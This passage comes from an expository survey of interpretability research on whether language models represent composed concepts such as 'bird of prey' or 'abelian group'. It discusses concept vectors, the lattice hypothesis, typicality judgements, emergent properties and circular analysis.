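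These results don't show that overlap causes the failures, because a combination that is rare in the training text might be both difficult and poorly represented. Lu and colleagues examined this in small models that they trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", so they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more closely with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did.

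They also compared 75 of these models that had the same training data but different random seeds. If the angles that matter are specific to each model, a model's own interference ranking should predict its errors better than the other models' rankings do. When the 75 rankings were ordered from worst to best at predicting a model's errors, the model's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the angles' predictive power seems to come from the shared training data.

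These results make it more plausible that angles matter for steering, but they don't test it. A direct test could use the 630 pairs formed by Subbiah and colleagues' 36 style traits, measuring the cosine between each pair's vectors at the layer where they are added and checking whether it predicts how much the two traits weaken when combined.

### What a successful combination shows

Even if two vectors reliably produce both traits, the model may not represent their combination. When the model gives a short answer in German, one vector may be changing the language while the other separately makes the model stop sooner. The studies of tones and styles score each trait separately, so a text could score well on both "casual" and "expert" by being casual in some sentences and expert in others. Such scores would also miss any new quality that arises from the combination, such as the icy tone a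 letter often has when it is both polite and hostile.

Radevski and colleagues' "and" vector worked with behaviours it wasn't trained on, so the model must have a fairly general way of combining instructions. This is evidence that combinations are predictable. It also leaves less need to assume that the model learned a separate representation for each pair.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because an edit can be too long or too weak for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the combination.

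A better test would use examples of all four cases: concise German, longer German, concise English and longer English. Their average activations give the interaction, as in the first section. One could then compare steering with three vectors: the sum of the German and conciseness vectors, that sum plus the interaction, and that sum plus a random vector of the same length as the interaction. If adding the interaction improved the result but adding the random vector did not, the model would have a usable component specific to concise German. The steering experiment with coloured shapes used a vector for each pair but never tested the sum of its parts. The experiments on traits do add the parts, but they never compare the sum with a vector from texts that have both traits.

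## Birds of prey and monoids: combinations fixed by definition

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the parts of a combination were. A definition fixes the parts in advance, regardless of a model's activations. For example, a bird of prey is a bird that hunts other animals. The most exact definitions are in mathematics, where many concepts build on earlier ones.

A semigroup is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set, and grouping makes no difference, so (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on form a semigroup under addition. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, which leaves any element it combines with unchanged. Including 0 makes the numbers a monoid. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse that cancels it, so including the negative numbers as well makes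 a group.

Definitions also show which concept includes which, since every group is a monoid but not every monoid is a group. They determine whether an object falls under a concept, so researchers can choose objects that meet one part of a definition but not another. Researchers still have to choose which definition to use, because equivalent definitions can have different parts. For example, a field, such as the fractions, can be defined as an integral domain with inverses or a division ring with commutativity (both are more general kinds of number system).

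### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats a composed concept as a region of activation space. Each attribute works like a linear probe, with a direction and a threshold that define a flat boundary. All the objects that have the attribute lie in the half-space on one side of that boundary. A composed concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap.

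Suppose the first coordinate measures flying and the second measures hunting, with a threshold of 1 for each. An eagle is at (2,2), a dove at (2,0) and a wolf at (0,2). Only the eagle passes both thresholds. Addition also works here, since the flying vector (2,0) plus the hunting vector (0,2) gives the eagle's position.

The two accounts differ when one attribute is very strong. A detector that adds the coordinates and requires a total of at least 3 accepts the eagle and rejects the dove and the wolf. But it also accepts a goose at (4,0), which flies long distances and doesn't hunt. Intersection rejects the goose because it requires both attributes.

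Intersection is compatible with additive storage, because it describes where the representations of birds of prey lie, not how they are formed. Under intersection, the detectors for flying and hunting are enough to identify a bird of prey, so the combination needs no detector of its own. If the hypothesis is right, "bird of prey" is predictable from its parts but not separately detectable in the sense used in the first section.

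The word "lattice" comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs each set of attributes with the objects that have all of them. Any two concepts in a lattice have a *meet*, the most general concept that falls under both, and a *join*, the most specific concept that covers both. Xiong proves that attributes with thresholds always produce a lattice, but any table of objects and attributes does, so random directions would produce one too. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether the lattice matches real concepts.

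Xiong tested this on WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. The five domains ranged from 1,009 objects (events) to 7,704 (plants). GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposed 60 to 184 attributes per domain, such as "lays eggs", and labeled which objects had them. Xiong then fitted a direction for each attribute in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

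| Task | Random | Plain averages | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of animals, plants and food | 45–48 | 50–68 | 78–83 |
| Attributes of events and cognition | 48–50 | 52–68 | 70–75 |
| Which concept includes which: animals, plants and food | 33–51 | 51–67 | 57–77 |
| Which concept includes which: events and cognition | 49–50 | 53–59 | 61–70 |

Each fitted direction starts as the difference between the average of the objects with an attribute and the average of those without it. The fitting then gives less weight to directions in which objects vary a lot anyway. The fitted directions did better than the plain averages in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was inclusion among plants in Mistral-7B.

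The labels weaken the test because they come from GPT-4o, not from a definition that would provide an independent standard. A high score could mean only that language models trained on similar text classify objects similarly. Shared words may also raise the score, since Xiong computed each object's vector from its names. A direction fitted partly on "golden eagle" would probably do well on "bald eagle". A baseline that used only the words in the names would show how much they contribute to the score.

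### The minimum rule

To combine two concepts, Xiong gives each a profile, which lists its average readout for every attribute. The profile of the meet takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute, and the profile of the join takes the larger. Here are invented profiles for "bird" and "predator":

| | Flies | Hunts | Breathes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| predator | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
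| minimum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| maximum | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This seems backwards. A bird of prey flies and hunts, so its profile should resemble the maximum. The minimum keeps only what birds and predators share, which describes animals in general. Using the minimum also conflicts with Xiong's definition of the meet, which requires the attributes of both concepts. The minimum makes sense for degrees of membership, because something that is a bird to degree 0.9 and a predator to degree 0.6 is both to degree 0.6. For attributes, it has the same drawback as the conceptor AND of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, which keeps only the directions that two concepts share.

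The rule nevertheless did fairly well in Xiong's test. For 200 pairs of concepts per domain, it generally ranked the correct meet and join higher than did a baseline that looked for concepts near the average of the two vectors, which points in the same direction as their sum. The result seems to favour the lattice over addition, although only the rule benefited from GPT-4o's labels.

In Xiong's examples, the top candidates for a meet look more like related concepts than intersections. For "horse" and "zebra", they were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. For "eagle" and "falcon", they included "hawk", which is neither, and "bird of prey", which covers both and so should be a candidate for the join.

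*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a more direct test on sparse autoencoders. The researchers matched concepts to nodes in a lattice of latents and checked whether the node for a combination was the meet of the nodes for its parts. When both nodes existed, this was true in at most 4 per cent of cases. The meet detected the combination well (an F1 above 70) in at most 7 per cent of cases, except for the combination of a space and a capital letter, where the figure was 36 per cent. These results do not support the lattice hypothesis, although, as with yellow shovels, the fault may lie in the dictionary rather than the model.

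### The ingredients of a monoid

Mathematical definitions make GPT-4o's labels unnecessary. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff studied 201 mathematical concepts in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but did so in 38 per cent of the texts. To get a vector for each concept, Gangloff averaged the activations at the last position of each of its texts and subtracted the average over all concepts. A later section covers the attempt to steer with these vectors.

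For 14 mathematical structures, Gangloff listed the concepts in the definition, called the *ingredients*, and looked for the weighted sum of their vectors that came closest to the structure's vector. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − |v − u|² / |v|²

where v is the vector of the structure and u is the closest sum. As the first section mentioned, the ingredients did little better than random concepts, with an R² of about 0.2 against 0.12 to 0.17. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from what mathematical concepts have in common. A structure's own ingredients fitted better than those of another structure in about 60 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50.

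The test favored addition, because it used the structure's own vector to choose the weights. Noise limits the fit, but it can't explain a result this low. The vectors had a reliability of about 0.70 when Gangloff compared separate halves of the texts, so a perfect rule should score far above 0.2. The small number of structures is a more serious limitation, especially as they overlap. For example, "group" is an ingredient of "abelian group", which is an ingredient of "ring" and "module".

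About half of the 14 definitions also do more than list properties, because they assign different roles to their parts. A ring, for example, is an abelian group under addition and a monoid under multiplication, with a rule connecting the two operations. A sum of the vectors for "abelian group", "monoid" and "distributivity" leaves out which operation has which properties. This is the binding problem again, and intersecting half-spaces wouldn't solve it either. Seven simpler definitions, including those for monoids, groups and trees, only add properties to one existing structure, but 14 structures are too few to test reliably whether these seven fit better.

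Gangloff also tried the vector arithmetic behind "king" minus "man" plus "woman". A group is a monoid with inverses, and a division ring is a ring with inverses. If requiring inverses always changes the representation in the same way, "group" minus "monoid" should point in the same direction as "division ring" minus "ring". Across 21 such pairs covering six requirements, the average cosine between these differences was only 0.03 to 0.06 when the requirement was the same, and 0.005 to 0.014 when it was different.

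Even identical true offsets wouldn't have a measured cosine of 1, because subtracting two similar vectors removes much of the signal and keeps all the noise. Suppose each vector has length 1, noise makes up 30 per cent of its squared length, and the two vectors in a pair have a cosine of 0.5. The offset then has a squared length of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and noise contributes 0.6 of that. Identical true offsets would then have a measured cosine of about 0.4. The observed values are still much lower, so "add inverses" has at most a weak common direction.

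The results were similar for combinations such as "quotient ring" and "quotient group". Gangloff applied four operations, including taking a quotient, to six structures, which gave 22 of the 24 possible combinations. The average cosine between offsets was 0.06 for the same operation and 0.02 for different operations. This design resembles the grid of words and grammatical classes that Houghton and colleagues used. Splitting the data into halves, as they did, could show how much of the disagreement among the offsets is interaction and how much is noise.

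None of these tests excludes a non-linear rule. But researchers usually combine concept vectors by adding and subtracting them, and that works poorly here.

### What word statistics can explain

Gangloff repeated every concept-vector test with a much simpler representation of the same texts. It records the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, gives more weight to those that few other texts contain, and compresses the result into 512 numbers. It contains no information about word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

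This baseline aligned the offsets better than the language models did, with an average cosine of 0.17 for pairs that add the same requirement. This is probably because texts about groups and division rings both tend to mention inverses, while texts about monoids and rings mention them less. The baseline was also better at identifying which concept a text was about, ranking a text about the concept above other texts in 98 per cent of comparisons, compared with 72 to 79 per cent for the concept vectors over most of the network's depth.

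The choice of token position explains much of this second gap. When Gangloff averaged activations over all positions in a text instead of using only the last one, the concept vectors succeeded in 95 to 97 per cent of comparisons. But averages of the input embeddings, which the model looks up before any processing, already succeeded in 90 to 91 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to come from vocabulary. The composition results are for the last position, so they don't show how well vectors averaged over whole texts would compose.

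Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assumed that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. They proved that, under this assumption, the main directions of word2vec vectors should separate broad categories first, such as plants and animals, and finer ones later, such as birds and fish. The pattern appeared in real word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to predict the next word.

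Their model also reproduced an earlier finding that the difference between a specific concept and a more general one is nearly at right angles to the general one. Researchers had explained this by what a language model needs to be able to do, such as changing "bird" to "fish" without making "animal" less likely. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same geometry from co-occurrence alone. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* goes further and argues that the right angles are trivial in high-dimensional spaces, where even unrelated vectors are usually almost perpendicular.

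### Which concept includes which

Every group is a monoid, so a text about groups is in a sense also about monoids. Gangloff tested whether concept vectors reflect this, using 97 structures and 520 pairs in which one structure includes the other. The measure is the score of texts about one concept on a second concept's vector, divided by the score of the second concept's own texts on that vector. A ratio of 1 means both sets of texts score equally, and 0 means the first concept's texts score no higher than average.

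The ratio fell as the number of steps between two concepts in the hierarchy grew, so the vectors reflect how closely related the concepts are. To test for inclusion, Gangloff compared pairs in which one concept includes the other, such as monoid and group, with pairs the same number of steps apart in which neither does. Depending on the model and layer, the ratio was higher for the inclusion pairs in 49 to 55 per cent of comparisons, where chance is 50. Word statistics also gave 50 per cent.

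These results don't exclude a modest effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the average ratio for concepts three, four and five steps apart was 0.42, 0.34 and 0.26 with inclusion, and 0.37, 0.22 and 0.18 without it. The difference is in the expected direction at all three distances, and the confidence interval for that model's 55 per cent runs from 43 to 66 per cent. But after Gangloff removed what word statistics could predict, the ratios no longer fell with distance, and the comparisons remained close to chance.

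A second test compared the two directions within each pair. Texts about groups should score higher on "monoid" than texts about monoids do on "group", because some monoids aren't groups. The expected difference appeared in 54 to 59 per cent of pairs, and again every confidence interval included chance.

When two concept vectors have a positive dot product, they pass this test if and only if the more general concept has the shorter vector. Apart from a correction for noise, the ratio from "group" to "monoid" is the dot product of their vectors divided by the squared length of "monoid". The ratio in the other direction is the same dot product divided by the squared length of "group", so the two ratios can differ only if the vectors have different lengths. For example, if "monoid" is (1,0) and "group" is (1,1), the dot product is 1, and the ratios are 1 and 1/2.

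The result is therefore also evidence about composition, because if each new requirement added a vector at right angles to the parent concept's vector, the more specific concept would always have the longer vector and the test would always succeed.

### The model knows more than its concept vectors show

The negative results could mean that the models don't represent these concepts properly. Gangloff checked this with questions about particular mathematical objects. A group is abelian if the order in which its elements are combined never matters. The integers under addition are an abelian group. The six ways of rearranging three items form a group called S₃, which isn't abelian because the order of two rearrangements can matter.

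Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones such as "S₃ is an abelian group", and tested it on structures it hadn't been trained on. The scores covered only members and near misses like S₃, which meet the definition of a parent concept but not the full definition. The probe ranked true statements above false ones in about 85 per cent of comparisons in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98 per cent in the 32-billion one. A probe trained on word counts did so in 20 per cent, far below chance.

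When Gangloff averaged out the information about which structure the statement mentioned, the probe's score fell to 41 to 43 per cent, so it wasn't just detecting objects that belong to many structures. The activations therefore show whether a particular object belongs to a particular structure. However, the probe detects a general signal for truth that appears once the model has processed a complete statement, and it doesn't identify a separate component for "abelian group".

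The ordinary concept vectors fail on the same cases. Texts about S₃ score higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers do. S₃ is the standard example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it tend to discuss both groups and commutativity. As in the text about a yellow bucket beside a red shovel, both parts are present but the combination is absent. Negation also makes little difference to the scores, and "the integers are not a field" scores about the same as "the integers are a field". Gangloff describes the vectors as measuring what a text is about.

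Gangloff then built other vectors, also by subtracting averages. The *statement direction* is the average over true statements of the form "x is a group" minus the average over false ones. The *question direction* compares members and non-members in questions such as "Is x a group?", using the activation at the end of the object's name. The word "group" comes after that point, so the activation can only contain what the model associates with the object. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a member of a structure ranked above a non-member, for objects not used to build the vector.

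| Scored on | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 48–61 | 55–76 | 73–89 |
| Statements (32B model only) | 45–67 | 80–91 | 66–73 |
| Questions | 44–52 | 58–70 | 82–89 |

For membership, the failure comes from how researchers build the concept vector, not from the model. The question direction changes the texts, the position and what gets subtracted together, so it isn't clear which change matters most. The position may matter most, because an emotion usually applies to a whole text, while a mathematical property belongs to a particular object. But subtracting non-members from the same area of mathematics may help just as much, since it removes the topic that members and non-members share.

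The new vectors still do poorly on near misses in ordinary texts. Gangloff compared six pairs of objects, such as S₃ and the integers for "abelian group", using texts about each object. Neither new vector gave the right result for more than two pairs. Six pairs is a very small sample, but this is the closest test of whether a vector has captured the full definition.

Gangloff tested the new vectors only on membership. Nobody has checked whether the question direction for "monoid" is close to a sum of the question directions for the concepts that define it, so poor composition could still come from the model itself.

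### Learned maps from a concept to its parent

A different method recovers hierarchies much better than averaging does. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Tokyo is part of". They approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer to the activation for "Japan" at a later one. Running this map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations for cities.

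They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example fitting on the other continents and testing on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the correct parent 75 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 55 per cent, and the plain average of each parent's members, which is closest to an ordinary concept vector, reached 40 per cent. As with Xiong's fitted directions and Gangloff's question direction, the activations contained information that a simple average did not capture.

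This is compatible with the chance-level results on inclusion. The researchers set the direction of a map from Tokyo to Japan by specifying which concept is the child. They didn't test whether the activations alone are enough to tell which of two concepts includes the other. They also kept only the relations the model already knew, and fitted a separate map for each domain and level of the hierarchy.

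The models don't always use the parent that the maps identify. Sakata and colleagues tried to change a model's prediction by subtracting the direction for the true parent and adding the direction for a different one. This worked in 56 per cent of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 12 to 55 per cent in Qwen3 14B, depending on the domain. The maps had identified the correct parent in 58 to 90 per cent of cases in Qwen3 14B.

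Successful edits could also change higher levels. After the researchers moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama also placed it in Northern Africa and Africa. Among edits that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. Because the broader levels changed more often than the edited one, the model probably doesn't work out the continent from the country. An edit like the one to Tiberias may instead carry general information about Africa that is enough to change the continent but not always the country.

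Sakata and colleagues used only hierarchies in which every item has a single parent. Their maps can recover that an eagle is a bird, but these hierarchies leave out concepts like "bird of prey", which combine two parents.

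## Human judgement as the test of a composed concept

Most composed concepts have no definition as exact as that of a monoid. Researchers cannot prove that a vector built from "yellow" and "shovel" represents yellow shovels, so they often rely on human judgement. They list the texts that score highest on the vector, or the words closest to it, and readers decide whether the list looks right.

The argument for using human judgement to test a composed concept depends on three doubtful assumptions. The argument is that yellow shovels and birds of prey are our concepts, and we combine such concepts all the time, so we should be able to tell whether a combination is right. This assumes that people combine concepts by some known rule, that a faithful representation would agree with them, and that they judge the representation itself and not the name someone has given it.

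### The pet fish problem

Psychologists study concepts partly through *typicality*, which is how good an example of a concept something is. For most people, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that something can be typical of a combined concept without being typical of either part. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

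This is a problem for rules that use only the typicality scores, such as the minimum rule in the previous section. Suppose people rate a guppy 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. The minimum is 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the product is 0.15, but people might rate the guppy 0.9 as a pet fish.

Adding vectors avoids this problem. If "pet" is (1,0), "fish" is (0,1) and a guppy is (1,1), the guppy's cosine is 0.71 with either word but 1 with their sum, which makes it a more typical pet fish than it is a pet or a fish. A dog at (1,0) has a cosine of 1 with "pet" but only 0.71 with the sum. The pet fish problem is therefore not evidence against additive representations.

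### Properties that appear or disappear

Addition works less well for what the psychologist James Hampton called *emergent attributes*, which people give to a combination but to neither of its parts. For example, a pet bird probably lives in a cage, but most pets and most birds don't. People can learn such attributes from real examples or work them out by reasoning, so their judgements draw on more than the two concepts.

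Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, built a benchmark of 12,315 phrases, each paired with a property of one of three types. They took the phrases from comparisons in books, news and online writing, such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Being unstable is an *emergent* property of an apple on a toothpick, since neither apples nor toothpicks are usually unstable. Being red is a *component* property, which the combination inherits from the apple. A *cancelled* property is one that a part has and the combination lacks, such as crispness in a rotten apple.

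Human judgements are not additive when a modifier cancels one of the noun's usual properties. A peeled apple is no longer red, but a peeled tomato is still red. If "peeled" contributed the same vector to both phrases, it would change a linear readout for "red" by the same amount in both, so it couldn't make the apple clearly not red and leave the tomato as red as before. To match these judgements, a representation would need a component that depends on the particular combination of modifier and noun. Even if people judge a vector sum to be a poor representation of peeled apples, the sum could still accurately describe what the model does.

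The benchmark tests what models write, not their activations. In two of the tasks, a model must name an emergent or cancelled property of a phrase. In another, it must add a modifier to a noun to give the phrase a specified emergent property. The emergence score is the property's relevance to the phrase minus its relevance to the more relevant part, or zero if the result is negative. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. GPT-4o rated the relevance, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.85. The table gives the scores out of 100 for two OpenAI models from 2024, which newer models have since overtaken.

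| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | People | Benchmark's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an emergent property | 40.8 | 43.5 | 49.2 | 58.4 |
| Name a cancelled property | 55.5 | 68.4 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Complete a phrase | 20.4 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 59.9 |

(The human scores come from five students, and where several took the same test, Song and colleagues used the best result.)

People did better than both models on emergent properties, but o1 did better than people on cancelled ones. Models also had trouble distinguishing the types of property. GPT-4o recognised 90 per cent of emergent properties but only 37 per cent of component ones, most of which it called emergent. Majority votes among three people were right for 87 per cent of emergent properties and 79 per cent of component ones.

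People disagree quite often about whether a property comes from a combination or from its parts. A standard measure of agreement is *kappa*, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Among the annotators who labelled the benchmark, kappa was 0.31 for the candidate emergent properties and 0.41 for the cancelled ones, and the majority decided each label. When new annotators checked samples of the finished benchmark, kappa was about 0.5.

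Training in philosophy doesn't remove such disagreements. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had a language model propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as "friend" and "game". The two researchers and three philosophy students judged whether 60 of these counterexamples were valid. All five accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun." But four denied that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, while the fifth found it plausible that it is.

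Pairs of raters gave the same verdict in 57 to 78 per cent of cases, but their kappa ranged from only 0.10 to 0.38. On average, the raters accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples. Two people who each accepted that share at random would agree 56 per cent of the time, so actual agreement of 68 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.26. The raters still agreed more often than they would by chance, so some counterexamples seem to be better than others, but one person's verdict is a poor standard for borderline cases.

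### Typical birds in language models

Even when people agree, a model's representation may not match their judgement. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with ratings that psychologists published in the 1970s. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture.

They first grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. The models' vectors therefore capture much of the human division into categories.

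To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT reached 0.38, and older word vectors such as word2vec also did better than most large language models. They conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose finer distinctions.

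Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders. They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of latents active for both by the number active for at least one. If "bird" activates latents 1 to 4 and "robin" activates latents 3 to 6, the words share two of six latents, for a similarity of 0.33. In many settings this measure recovered the human categories less well than cosine similarity did, even though people can often interpret individual latents. Its correlations with typicality were around zero for most categories, and it matched the model's cosine similarities more closely than the human ratings.

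The main results are for a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, though other models and autoencoders gave similar results. Results for single categories are also noisy. One of the original psychological studies had six items in each of its eight categories, and with six items, chance gives rank correlations a standard deviation of about 0.45.

Both experiments use ordinary categories, so they don't test whether typicality is right for a combination such as "pet fish". One could ask people how typical guppies, dogs and trout are as pets, as fish and as pet fish, then check whether the sum of the vectors for "pet" and "fish" ranks the animals as people rank them for pet fish. A match would support using addition to predict typicality, but it wouldn't show that the model has a separate representation of pet fish.

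### What a mismatch can mean

The correlations may be weak because the cosine with the category's name is a poor measure of typicality. Suppose "bird" is at (3,0), "robin" at (3,1) and "penguin" at (3,−1). Both animals have a cosine of 0.95 with "bird", so only a probe that reads the second coordinate could show which is more typical. This is a serious possibility, because Gangloff's concept vectors also missed information about membership that other directions in the same activations captured. A fairer test would train a probe on the typicality ratings for some categories and test it on others.

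The model may also have a different concept from people's. It could represent "bird" more as a biologist would, so that a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. It could also associate penguins strongly with birds because writers often mention that penguins are birds and rarely need to say this about robins. To support this explanation, researchers would have to show that the model uses the different concept, for example by applying an unfamiliar property of birds to penguins as readily as to robins.

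Human expectations may themselves be the wrong standard. The 1970s ratings include the bat as an atypical bird, so a model that correctly separated bats from birds would score worse. People also rate squash as a less typical fruit than an orange, though botanically it is just as much a fruit. It may likewise be wrong to expect "yellow shovel" to keep every latent of "shovel", because some of those latents may represent something other than the shovel.

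Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a representation accurately reflects what the model does. A 340-million-parameter BERT model matched the human categories at least as well as models a hundred times larger, and word2vec came close to the larger models. Much of the match probably comes from patterns in which words appear in similar contexts, and a model can capture those patterns without combining concepts as people do.

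### Names and chosen examples

People who judge a representation usually see a name and some examples, and both can mislead them. Bolik and colleagues used shared latents to find groups of similar text excerpts, and described one group as relating to political conferences. Its first ten excerpts include a UN summit and a meeting of Canadian ministers, but also the head of Microsoft at an innovation festival, a panel on natural beauty and researchers at a cancer centre. Someone who reads the name first will notice the summits and may excuse the rest. The name "events and institutions in a named place" would fit at least as well, and four of the ten excerpts mention New York.

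The name of a composed concept makes this worse, because readers then know which parts to look for. If a vector is named "yellow shovel", texts about yellow buckets and garden shovels will both seem relevant, even though separate detectors for "yellow" and "shovel" would find them just as well. Readers would need to judge texts that contain both parts without the combination, before learning how those texts scored.

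A method that mostly fails can also yield convincing examples if researchers select the best ones. If one in a thousand of the 70,000 PolySAE interactions had looked right by accident, the researchers would still have had 70 good examples to choose from. "Star" and "coffee" giving "Starbucks" is persuasive partly because readers already know the answer. The share of good results in a random sample is much more informative than a few striking cases.

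A simple control would be to show people the same examples under the proposed name, under another plausible name and without any name. If they accepted the other name just as often, their agreement would not be evidence for the proposed name.

### Judges who never see the model

Another solution is to have people judge only the test material. Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, studied how activations change as a phrase becomes more specific. One set of phrases narrows the meaning, as in "report", "audit report" and "environmental audit report". A control set adds details that readers would mostly assume anyway, as in "report", "written report" and "written dated report". Another dataset expresses 40 properties, such as being hot, in five languages. (The paper calls these datasets "probes", but they are collections of sentences, not linear probes.)

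After fixing the datasets, Godoy Ortiz ran three blind studies with volunteers who saw no model output and did not know the hypothesis.

| Question | Judgements | Match with intended answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two phrases narrows its starting term more? | 180 | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| Does one added detail make the term more specific, or would readers already assume it? | 480 | 82.3% | 0.65 |
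| Does a sentence in another language express the same property? | 960 | 94.5% | 0.72–0.89 |

(The second kappa compares the judges with the intended labels, and the others compare the judges with each other.)

Three people answered the first question and three others the second. For the third, native speakers of German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese judged real matches and decoys. The second question was harder because the judges saw each step by itself. When the researcher combined the answers for each sequence of phrases, the judges confirmed all 20 control sequences and 17 of the 20 meant to narrow the meaning. The exceptions were the sequences for "blanket", "camera" and "toy". The main analysis included these three, so it would be useful to repeat it without them.

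These agreement figures are much higher than those for emergent properties or philosophical counterexamples, probably because the questions are more concrete. They show only that people recognise the intended difference between the phrases. The evidence that models represent it comes from the activations of four models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters. When activations were averaged over all the words in a sentence, narrowing the meaning moved them further than the control did at every layer. It also reduced the spread between different wordings more than the control did at 97 to 100 per cent of layers.

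Plain addition could explain the larger movement, since the vector for "environmental" may be longer than the one for "written". The reduced spread is harder to explain this way, because adding the same vector to every wording would move them all without bringing them closer together. But the reduced spread could still result from some general non-linear effect of the added words, so it isn't evidence of a separate component for "environmental audit report". The blind studies do make it unlikely that the researcher's idea of specificity created the difference between the two sets.

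### What people can settle

Defenders of human judgement can reply that we can't do without it. A probe is a list of weights, which don't define what counts as a yellow shovel. Someone has to decide which texts describe one before anyone can test whether the probe detects yellow shovels. Even a mathematical definition needs a person to choose it and check that it covers the intended cases.

This is right, but it only justifies using people to label the texts. People can tell whether a text describes a yellow shovel, or a yellow bucket beside a red shovel, without knowing anything about the model. Researchers can then compare the detector's outputs with those labels, so nobody has to judge whether a vector looks like a yellow shovel. Researchers still need the detectors for "yellow" and "shovel" as a baseline.

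Disagreement between the people who label the texts limits what this comparison can show. If two careful readers agree on 80 per cent of the texts, a detector that copied one of them perfectly would score only 80 per cent against the other. Readers should agree almost every time about yellow shovels, but they will probably agree less about whether a letter has the icy tone that comes from being both polite and hostile. A detector for that tone will probably be harder to test, even though the tone is a better example of something that neither part has by itself.

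## Testing a composed concept with the probe that produced it

Checking a composed concept with the vectors used to build it is faster than collecting human labels. Suppose a probing method gives a vector u for "yellow" and a vector v for "shovel", both of length 1. Researchers add them to represent "yellow shovel", then compute the sum's readout on u and on v. Both readouts are high, so the sum appears to contain both concepts.

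This result follows from the addition alone. If c is the cosine between u and v, the sum has a readout of 1 + c on each vector and a length of √(2 + 2c), as in the steering examples earlier. Its cosine with each vector is therefore

(1 + c)/√(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

The sum of two vectors of equal length at right angles has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, regardless of the language model. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically about 0.014 in size, so their sum gives about the same result. The vectors for "yellow" and "shovel" could therefore both be meaningless and still pass this test.

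The cosine also rises with c and reaches 1, the test's best score, when u and v are identical and there is nothing to combine.

Scoring real texts doesn't remove the problem. For any activation h,

h·(u + v) = h·u + h·v

so the texts that score highest on the sum are simply those with the highest total for "yellow" and "shovel". Finding that they also score well on the two separate vectors adds nothing. The sum can still pick out yellow shovels in a purely additive model, as the first section showed for "both", but it uses no evidence beyond the two separate readouts.

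Steering can be circular in the same way. Adding u + v to an activation raises the readout on u at that layer by 1 + c before any later layer has processed the change.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call a related mistake "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

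They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions. They split the scans in half only after this selection, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

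When they selected the points without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75 per cent for the kind of object and to chance for the task. The finding about the kind of object was therefore real, but the circular analysis had made both findings look equally strong.

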